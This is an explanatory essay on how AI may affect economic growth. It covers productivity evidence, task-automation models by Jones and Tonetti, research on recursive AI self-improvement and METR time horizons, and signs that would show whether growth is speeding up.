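
In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, written for the Federal Reserve, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) assess the national evidence, mostly as of June 2026. They judge that AI has had a small effect on total productivity so far. They attribute the recent rise in American productivity growth mainly to changes that came before generative AI spread.

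Frey reports that output per hour grew at an annual rate of 1.8% in the fourth quarter of 2025. It grew by about 3% a year during the computer boom of the late 1990s and early 2000s. Frey also cites a measure from the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco that adjusts for how hard people and machines are being worked, which grew by only 0.2% over the year. One quarter is weak evidence of a trend, and the two recent figures cover different periods.

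The national figures would look much the same whether or not software had a bottleneck. Software makes up about 2% of American GDP, so even a 30% rise in its output would add only about 0.6% to GDP, probably over several years. Carollo and colleagues report that most firms use AI only lightly or not at all, though adoption is growing fast. Weak national productivity growth is therefore better evidence of slow adoption than of bottlenecks.

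Prices give clearer evidence of a constraint, but that constraint is in the supply of AI itself. Spending on data centres has surged, and the prices of memory chips and some other inputs have risen because demand exceeds the capacity to make them. Carollo and colleagues think these prices may rise further for a time. The two-task example predicts this pattern, because fast growth in one input makes the scarce one more valuable. Unlike the supply of a reviewer's attention, though, the supply of memory chips can grow as factories expand.

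Software prices have risen too, which is odd if AI has made software much cheaper to produce. Carollo and colleagues suggest that new AI features may explain part of the rise. The rise would also make sense if writing code was only a small part of the cost of selling software, but they don't test that explanation.

### Telling a bottleneck from slow adoption

If a firm's output has barely risen, it may have a bottleneck, or its staff may not be using AI much yet. The measurements in the table would differ between the two cases.

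| Measurement | If adoption is the limit | If a later step is the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Finished output of the heaviest AI users | Rises almost as much as the work AI speeds up | Rises much less |
| Work waiting at the next step | Little change | Grows |
| Effect of giving AI to more people at the first step | Finished output rises | The queue grows |
| Effect of adding people at the next step | About the same as before AI | Larger than before AI |

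Waiting times at the company that He and colleagues studied fit the right-hand column. Nearly all the company's new code came from AI, so slow adoption can't explain why reviews took longer. But nobody has published the other measurements for the company, and the study counted code instead of finished products.

The most direct test would be for a company with many similar teams to randomly give some of them extra reviewers and others AI tools. If review is the bottleneck, the reviewers should raise the number of finished features more than the tools do, and their effect should be larger in teams that already use AI heavily. Tracking faults for a year or more would help, since a team can finish faster by checking less.

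Time will also show which explanations for unused apps are right. If people are just slow to discover new software, the apps launched in 2025 should gain users in their second and third years. If developers aren't testing and improving their apps enough, better search and more advertising will make little difference. If people have no more time to give to apps, new apps can gain users only by taking them from old ones. The app stores' records of time spent in each app would show this.

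## How fast the remaining tasks can be automated

Growth over the next few decades depends mostly on how quickly tasks are automated, whether people end up doing 5% of all tasks or none. If machines can produce unlimited output in the automated tasks and displaced workers move into the remaining ones, maximum total output is proportional to (1/f)^(1/(1−σ)), where f is the fraction of tasks that people still do.

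Jones and Tonetti estimate that people still did 19% of tasks in 2023. The table starts from that figure and compares three automation rates. The lowest, 1.7% of the remaining tasks a year, is their estimate for American private business since 1950, and 4% is the starting rate when they fit their model to the computer industry. The highest, 34%, would cut the human share from 19% to 1% by 2030. This roughly matches a prediction on the blog Bayesian Investor that AI will outperform people on every task that growth requires by about 2030.

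| Remaining tasks automated each year | Years for the human share to halve | Years to go from 19% to 1% | Yearly rise in the ceiling, σ = 0.2 | Yearly rise in the ceiling, σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7% | 40 | 172 | 2.2% | 3.5% |
| 4% | 17 | 72 | 5.2% | 8.5% |
| 34% | 1.7 | 7 | 68% | 130% |

Raising σ from 0.2 to 0.5 less than doubles the growth of the ceiling, but moving from the slowest automation rate to the fastest multiplies that growth more than thirtyfold. So someone can accept a low σ and still expect very fast growth. Actual output would lag behind the ceiling while firms built the machines.

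### How automation speeds itself up

In Jones and Tonetti's model, a firm hands a task to a machine sooner if machines improve faster, or if wages rise relative to the cost of machines, which happens as each worker gets more capital to work with. When capital's share of income is steady, the automation rate is:

automation rate = (machines' lead over people + growth of capital per worker) / μ

In the formula, μ (mu) measures how sharply machines' ability falls from one task to the next hardest. Jones and Tonetti set it at 3.46 to match the history of automation since 1950. If machines improve 3.6 points a year faster than people and capital per worker grows by 2% a year, the formula gives an automation rate of 1.6% a year, close to their estimate of 1.7%. In the computer industry, where machines improved 9.5 points a year faster than people and capital per worker grew by 4.2% a year, the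 rate is 4%.

Both terms in the brackets can grow. Automation raises output, and the economy spends a fixed fraction of it on research. More research produces more ideas, which widen the machines' lead. Higher output also pays for more capital per worker. Jones and Tonetti call this loop a flywheel, and in their simulations the automation rate rises for decades.

A research step that only people can do would weaken the loop. Suppose machines did everything else without limit, but people still had to decide which experiments were worth running. If the number of researchers stayed the same and they got no better at deciding, research output would reach a ceiling, and the loop would no longer speed up technological progress. Technology would keep improving, but more and more slowly, because ideas get harder to find. With Jones and Tonetti's values, if the stock of ideas was growing 10% a year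 when research output stopped growing, it would grow 2.5% a year ten years later and 1% a year after thirty.

The literature review in Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci (2026), in *Bridging Distant Ideas*, describes both sides. Benjamin Jones, who co-wrote the 2019 paper with Charles Jones, argued in 2025 that the steps of research that are hard to improve will limit what AI adds to idea production. Tom Davidson and colleagues replied in 2026 with a model in which growth can explode despite such bottlenecks if machines take over tasks fast enough. The two positions are compatible, because a human step of fixed size eventually stalls the feedback loop, but one that shrinks fast enough does not.

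Bazzichi and colleagues give another reason automated research might produce smaller ideas. In their model, firms choose between combining closely related ideas, which is safer, and combining distant ones, which fails more often but earns more when it works. AI makes distant combinations easier, but it also helps rivals, so a firm that makes a breakthrough has a shorter monopoly. Beyond some level of automation, the threat from rivals can outweigh the benefit, and firms turn to incremental work. Knowledge may still grow faster because discoveries come more often, although in some of the simulations its growth eventually slows.

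The evidence is mixed on whether AI narrows the range of topics scientists study. According to Bazzichi and colleagues, one study of natural-science papers from 1980 to 2025 found that scientists who adopted AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't, while the range of topics shrank by nearly 5%. Another found that AI drew scientists towards neglected subjects, because research increased most on proteins whose structure had been unknown after the release of AlphaFold2, which predicts the shapes of proteins.

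### Two simulated futures

Jones and Tonetti run their model forward from 2020 under two assumptions. In one, AI continues the pattern of private business since 1950. In the other, all machines improve as fast as those in the computer industry.

If AI continues past patterns, growth in income per person rises from 2% a year to about 2.2% by 2050, 2.5% by 2075 and 2.9% by 2100. Jones and Tonetti put income in 2060 at 13% above its old trend, which is about six years of ordinary growth. But their growth rates imply a gain of only about 6% by 2060 and 13% around 2075, so the date may be a mistake. Either way, the effect is small. Their January draft put the gain at 4% by 2040 and 19% by 2060. Coey used the 4% figure in March to show how far economists were from AI optimists, less than three weeks before the new draft came out.

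If machines everywhere improve like computers, growth starts at 4.2% and approaches 10% by 2040. In the model, income becomes infinite shortly before 2060, unless people must always do some essential tasks. No real economy can have infinite income, so something outside the model, such as energy or land, would be limiting growth by then.

In slides for a talk on 1 May 2026, Jones called this case "Moore's Law Everywhere", after the steady doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. A graph in the slides marks growth rates of 4.7%, 7.3% and 13% without their years. The matching points in the March draft fall in 2020, 2030 and 2040. Bayesian Investor, whose author heard Jones speak, also dates the 13% to 2040.

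| Year | Growth, March draft | Income compared with the old trend, March draft | Growth, May slides | Income compared with the old trend, May slides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 4.2% | the same | 4.7% | the same |
| 2030 | 6.1% | 1.4 times | 7.3% | 1.5 times |
| 2040 | 9.6% | 2.4 times | 13% | 3.2 times |
| 2050 | | 7.4 times | | 23.5 times |

Projected income in 2050 differs threefold when the starting growth rate differs by half a percentage point. When growth speeds up further growth, small changes to the inputs lead to large differences within a few decades, so these long-range figures deserve little weight.

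In the simulation, the American economy grows by more than 4% a year from 2020 onwards, which did not happen. The table's dates are therefore better read as years since a switch to faster progress. If all machines began in 2027 to improve as fast as computers, growth would reach 13% around 2047.

Even in this case, the explosion takes decades to arrive. Jones and Tonetti's rough formula, which ignores most of the model's detail, gives 23 years from the start. In the full simulation it takes almost 40 years because of the weak links. They regard their two simulations as extremes and expect a mixture of both.

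Bayesian Investor reports an automation rate of about 2% a year along with the σ of 0.2. Entering both into the approximation for Φ gives 1.0, compared with 0.98 for the March values. Φ is almost unchanged because tasks had become harder to substitute but machines were taking them over faster.

### What the forecasts assume

| Forecast | Effect on growth | Speed of automation | σ | Robots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
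| Acemoglu (2024) | Less than 0.1 points a year added to TFP growth for a decade | A small share of tasks in ten years | Matters little for so small a share | Left out; the estimate covers generative AI |
| Aghion and Bunel (2024) | 0.7 points a year added to TFP growth for a decade | Different estimates from Acemoglu's | Matters little | Left out |
| Cowen (2025) | About 0.5 points a year added to growth | No rate given; about 30 years to replace the slow half of the economy | No figure given, but effectively below one | AI adds intelligence, not physical work |
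| Jones and Tonetti, past patterns | Growth of 2.5% by 2075 | 1.7% of remaining tasks a year at first | 0.3 | Counted with all other machines |
| Jones and Tonetti, computer industry | Growth near 10% by 2040 | 4% of remaining tasks a year at first | 0.3 | Improve as fast as computers |
| Bayesian Investor | Growth of at least 30% by 2040 | Every task that growth needs by about 2030 | Stops mattering once people are not the weak link | As capable as a typical person by about 2030 |

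Acemoglu's and Aghion and Bunel's figures are additions to TFP growth, while Jones and Tonetti's are total growth in income per person. Although the measures differ, Jones and Tonetti's simulation of past patterns adds only about 0.2 points to growth by 2050, less than Aghion and Bunel expected within a decade. The growth explosion in the model comes sometime after 2100, so we can infer little from it about the 2030s.

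Acemoglu reached his low figure by combining evidence on which tasks generative AI could affect with estimates of how much it would save on each. According to Bazzichi and colleagues, he thought firms could profitably automate only a limited share of tasks. He also thought the measured savings came mostly from easy tasks and would be smaller on harder tasks that depend on context. Aghion and Bunel disputed some of the numbers he used.

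Both estimates date from 2024, before agents that write and edit code by themselves came into wide use, and they now seem to undercount the tasks AI can do. Economists who expect modest growth have since changed their main argument. In 2024 they argued that the gain would be small because AI would do few tasks. In 2026 Charles Jones argued that it would stay small for a long time even if AI did all cognitive work, because the other tasks would hold output back. Further progress in chatbots or coding tools therefore can't refute the newer argument.

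AI's effect on annual growth depends on how quickly tasks are automated. Replacing all cognitive labour raises GDP by 19% in Jones's calculation, and Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) predicts that changes of this size will take a few decades. Spread over 30 years, a 19% gain adds about 0.6 points a year to growth, close to Cowen's guess. If it arrived in five years, it would add about 3.5 points a year. Growth forecasts can therefore differ widely even when they assume the same AI and the same σ.

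The high forecasts depend most on how soon robots can do general work as well as people. Bayesian Investor expects this around 2030, reads Jones's assumptions as implying the 2040s or later, and attributes nearly all of its disagreement with Jones to this difference.

### When AI improves AI

AI research could be the first part of the economy where progress speeds up further progress, because much of the work is writing code and AI is both the tool and the product. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask when AI progress would keep accelerating without extra researchers or computing power.

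One measure of AI progress is algorithmic efficiency, which rises as the computing needed to train a model of a given ability falls. The training time needed to match GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, has since fallen by a factor of 700, or about 2.5-fold a year. Efficiency would keep growing at the same rate if 1% better algorithms led to 1% more improvement a year. For growth to speed up, they would have to lead to more than 1% more improvement a year.

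Better algorithms affect later discoveries in two ways. They change how hard the next improvement is to find, and they make AI more capable, which helps with the research. The condition is:

direct effect + (effect of algorithms on AI capability × effect of AI capability on research) > 1

Suppose the direct effect is 0.5, because ideas get harder to find. Suppose also that 1% better algorithms make AI 0.5% more capable, and that 1% more capable AI speeds up research by 0.8%. The total is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9, which is less than 1, so the growth rate falls over time. If 1% more capable AI sped up research by 1.2%, the total would be 1.1 and progress would accelerate.

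Cunningham and colleagues compare this condition with real data using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines AI models' scores on many tests. They calculate that acceleration would sustain itself only if each additional point on the index made AI research at least 15% more productive. Based on engineers' reports of their own speed-ups, they estimate that the actual gain has been about 9% per point since coding agents appeared. If the gains compound, a model ten points better than the last makes research about 2.4 times as productive, short of the four times needed for self-sustaining acceleration.

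They call this a back-of-the-envelope calculation and think the gain has been rising, so they don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. The 9% could also be too high. The GitHub evidence showed that large gains in writing code shrink before they reach a finished release, and the same may happen between an engineer's code and a better model.

The gain per point may also fall if something AI needs becomes scarce:

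- **People.** AI may do some parts of research but not others, such as judging which ideas are promising. Running more copies of it then adds less and less.
- **Computing.** Researchers need chips to run experiments, to run the AI systems that help them and to train new models. Extra ideas for experiments may have to wait for chips, as drug candidates wait for places in trials.
- **Data.** Models may run out of high-quality data to learn from, though some researchers think most better algorithms work by getting more out of the same data.

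Outside the laboratory, higher output can pay for more chips and data, which would ease these limits. But past improvements in algorithms came while computing was growing quickly, and shortages of electricity or capital may slow that growth.

Cunningham and colleagues point out that fully automating AI research would not guarantee acceleration, because each improvement might be harder to find than the last. This contradicts the mathematician I. J. Good's 1965 claim that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" set off an intelligence explosion. Even if AI research did accelerate explosively, the wider economy might not, because AI could become excellent at optimising the benchmarks used in AI research while improving slowly at nursing, construction or negotiation.

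### Capability and efficiency

In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), Tadepalli, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, separates two kinds of AI progress. Capability is the share of AI research tasks that AI can do. Efficiency is how much research AI produces on those tasks from a given amount of computing. Older models treat research as one quantity, which implies that enough first-year students could match Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible.

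In his model, tasks are complements, and the number of human researchers and the amount of computing are both fixed. The table applies his formula with σ at 0.5. Human researchers working alone produce 1 unit of research. The columns show how much labour the AI systems supply relative to them.

| Share of research tasks AI can do | AI labour equal to the human researchers | 10 times | 100 times | 1,000 times |
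|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 3.6 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 90% | 2 | 11 | 55 | 92 |
| 99% | 2 | 11 | 101 | 926 |

If AI can do only half of the tasks, research never exceeds four times its starting level, however many AI researchers there are. If there is only as much AI labour as human labour, research only doubles, however many tasks AI can do, because the same chips have to cover more tasks. Fast growth therefore requires both more AI labour and AI that can do more of the tasks.

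In this model, an explosion therefore requires two quantities to more than double each time cumulative research effort doubles: the output that fixed computing can produce on automated tasks, and the ceiling set by human-only tasks. If either fails to, progress eventually slows, and extra progress on the other can't make up for it.

Tadepalli's best estimate is that doubling research effort doubles the human ceiling 3.45 times (95% range 0.6 to 8.2) and efficiency 1.07 times (95% range 0.45 to 2.5). The efficiency condition barely holds, and it is the weaker of the two in 80% of his simulations. An explosion occurs in 49% of all simulations.

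On these estimates, σ, which measures how easily tasks replace each other, would rarely decide whether AI research takes off. Tadepalli uses a σ of 0.61 for AI research. With Jones and Tonetti's 0.3, the 3.45 would fall to about 1.9, and with a σ of zero it would fall to about 1.3, which still satisfies the condition. The efficiency condition doesn't involve σ. The outcome would depend instead on how fast efficiency improves, and published estimates of that rate differ by a factor of ten. None of the simulations in the fifth with the slowest efficiency progress end in an explosion, compared with 85% of those in the fifth with the fastest.

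The 49% is not a forecast for the world, because the model counts only the chips that run AI researchers. It leaves out the chips needed for experiments and training, and a shortage of either could stop an explosion that the model allows. It also holds the stock of chips fixed, although companies are adding to it quickly.

Tadepalli's result is compatible with that of Cunningham and colleagues. They estimate how strong the loop is now, while people still do much of the work. He asks where it would lead if current rates of progress continued for a long time. A loop can be too weak to sustain itself today and become strong enough once people do a smaller share of the work.

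### Long tasks and physical work

Tadepalli's estimate of capability relies on a measure from METR, which also ran the trial with experienced developers. METR times skilled people on software and research tasks, then finds the task length at which an AI model succeeds on half its attempts. This length, called the time horizon, has doubled every four to seven months. If a model could do one-hour tasks, a model released two years later would be able to do 11-hour tasks with a seven-month doubling time, or 64-hour tasks with a four-month one.

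To convert time horizons into a share of tasks, Tadepalli assumes that each time task length doubles, a constant fraction of tasks are longer still. If half of the tasks that take more than 10 hours also take more than 20, each doubling of the time horizon halves the share of tasks AI can't do. At the pace METR measured, the human share of such tasks would halve every four to seven months, whereas Jones and Tonetti estimate that it halves every 40 years in the whole economy.

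Most of that gap exists because the two figures measure different things. METR's tasks come with clear instructions and checkable results, and a model needs to succeed only half the time. Few firms would accept that success rate for work such as payroll. The time horizon also leaves out what a task costs and whether a company has reorganised itself to use the AI. It is better read as an early sign of which work machines could take over than as a measure of the work they already do.

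The blog Bayesian Investor claims that the pattern will carry over to physical work. It cites ALOHA Unleashed and π0, two research projects on robots that learn to handle objects, as signs that better software can make up for clumsy hardware. The projects show that robots can learn delicate movements, but they don't measure how many hours of paid work robots do or what that work costs. The claim is hard to check because robotics has no widely used equivalent of METR's time horizon.

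The history of self-driving cars suggests caution about how fast physical tasks can be automated. More than 20 years have passed since driverless cars completed a 2005 desert race organised by DARPA, the American military's research agency. Jones uses self-driving cars as his example of how slowly a transformation can arrive after the technology appears to work. Driving is hard to automate because errors can kill people, but that is also true of rewiring a house or looking after a patient.

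People can also keep doing the rest of a job long after part of it is automated. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would soon read scans better. Reading scans was only one of radiologists' tasks, and Jones notes that there are now more radiologists than in 2016 and that they earn more.

### Signs that the pace is changing

Economic growth will be a late and ambiguous signal. If AI continues past patterns, growth will be about 2.2% in 2050, and ordinary booms and recessions will easily hide the extra 0.2 points. If machines everywhere started improving as fast as computers, growth would exceed 4% almost at once. Several years of growth that fast would be strong evidence of a change, but 2% growth would show only that the change had not begun.

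Repeating Jones and Tonetti's count of automated tasks would be more direct, but it would take a long time to give an answer. Bayesian Investor notes that their data end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much effect from recent AI. If the human share of tasks falls by 1.7% a year, it will go from 19% in 2023 to about 17% in 2030, compared with about 14% if it falls by 4% a year. Because the count relies on ChatGPT's judgement, it may not be precise enough to distinguish these two outcomes, though it would almost certainly show a fall to 1%.

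AI companies could provide much earlier evidence. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish how fast their algorithms are becoming more efficient, how they divide their research budgets among people, data, experiments and running AI, and what share of technical advances AI produces. Knowing the efficiency figure would reduce Tadepalli's uncertainty more than knowing all his other inputs combined. The budget breakdown would help identify the bottleneck. If AI systems became much cheaper to run while the share spent on experiments kept rising, experiments would probably be the bottleneck.

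The prices of hands-on services would be a useful sign of how fast physical work is being automated. Care, repairs and building have been getting more expensive relative to manufactured goods for decades, as Baumol's theory predicts. If robots began doing this work at scale, its relative price should start to fall, at least where the law lets robots do it and competition makes firms pass on the savings. Bayesian Investor's forecast implies that the fall should begin by the early 2030s.
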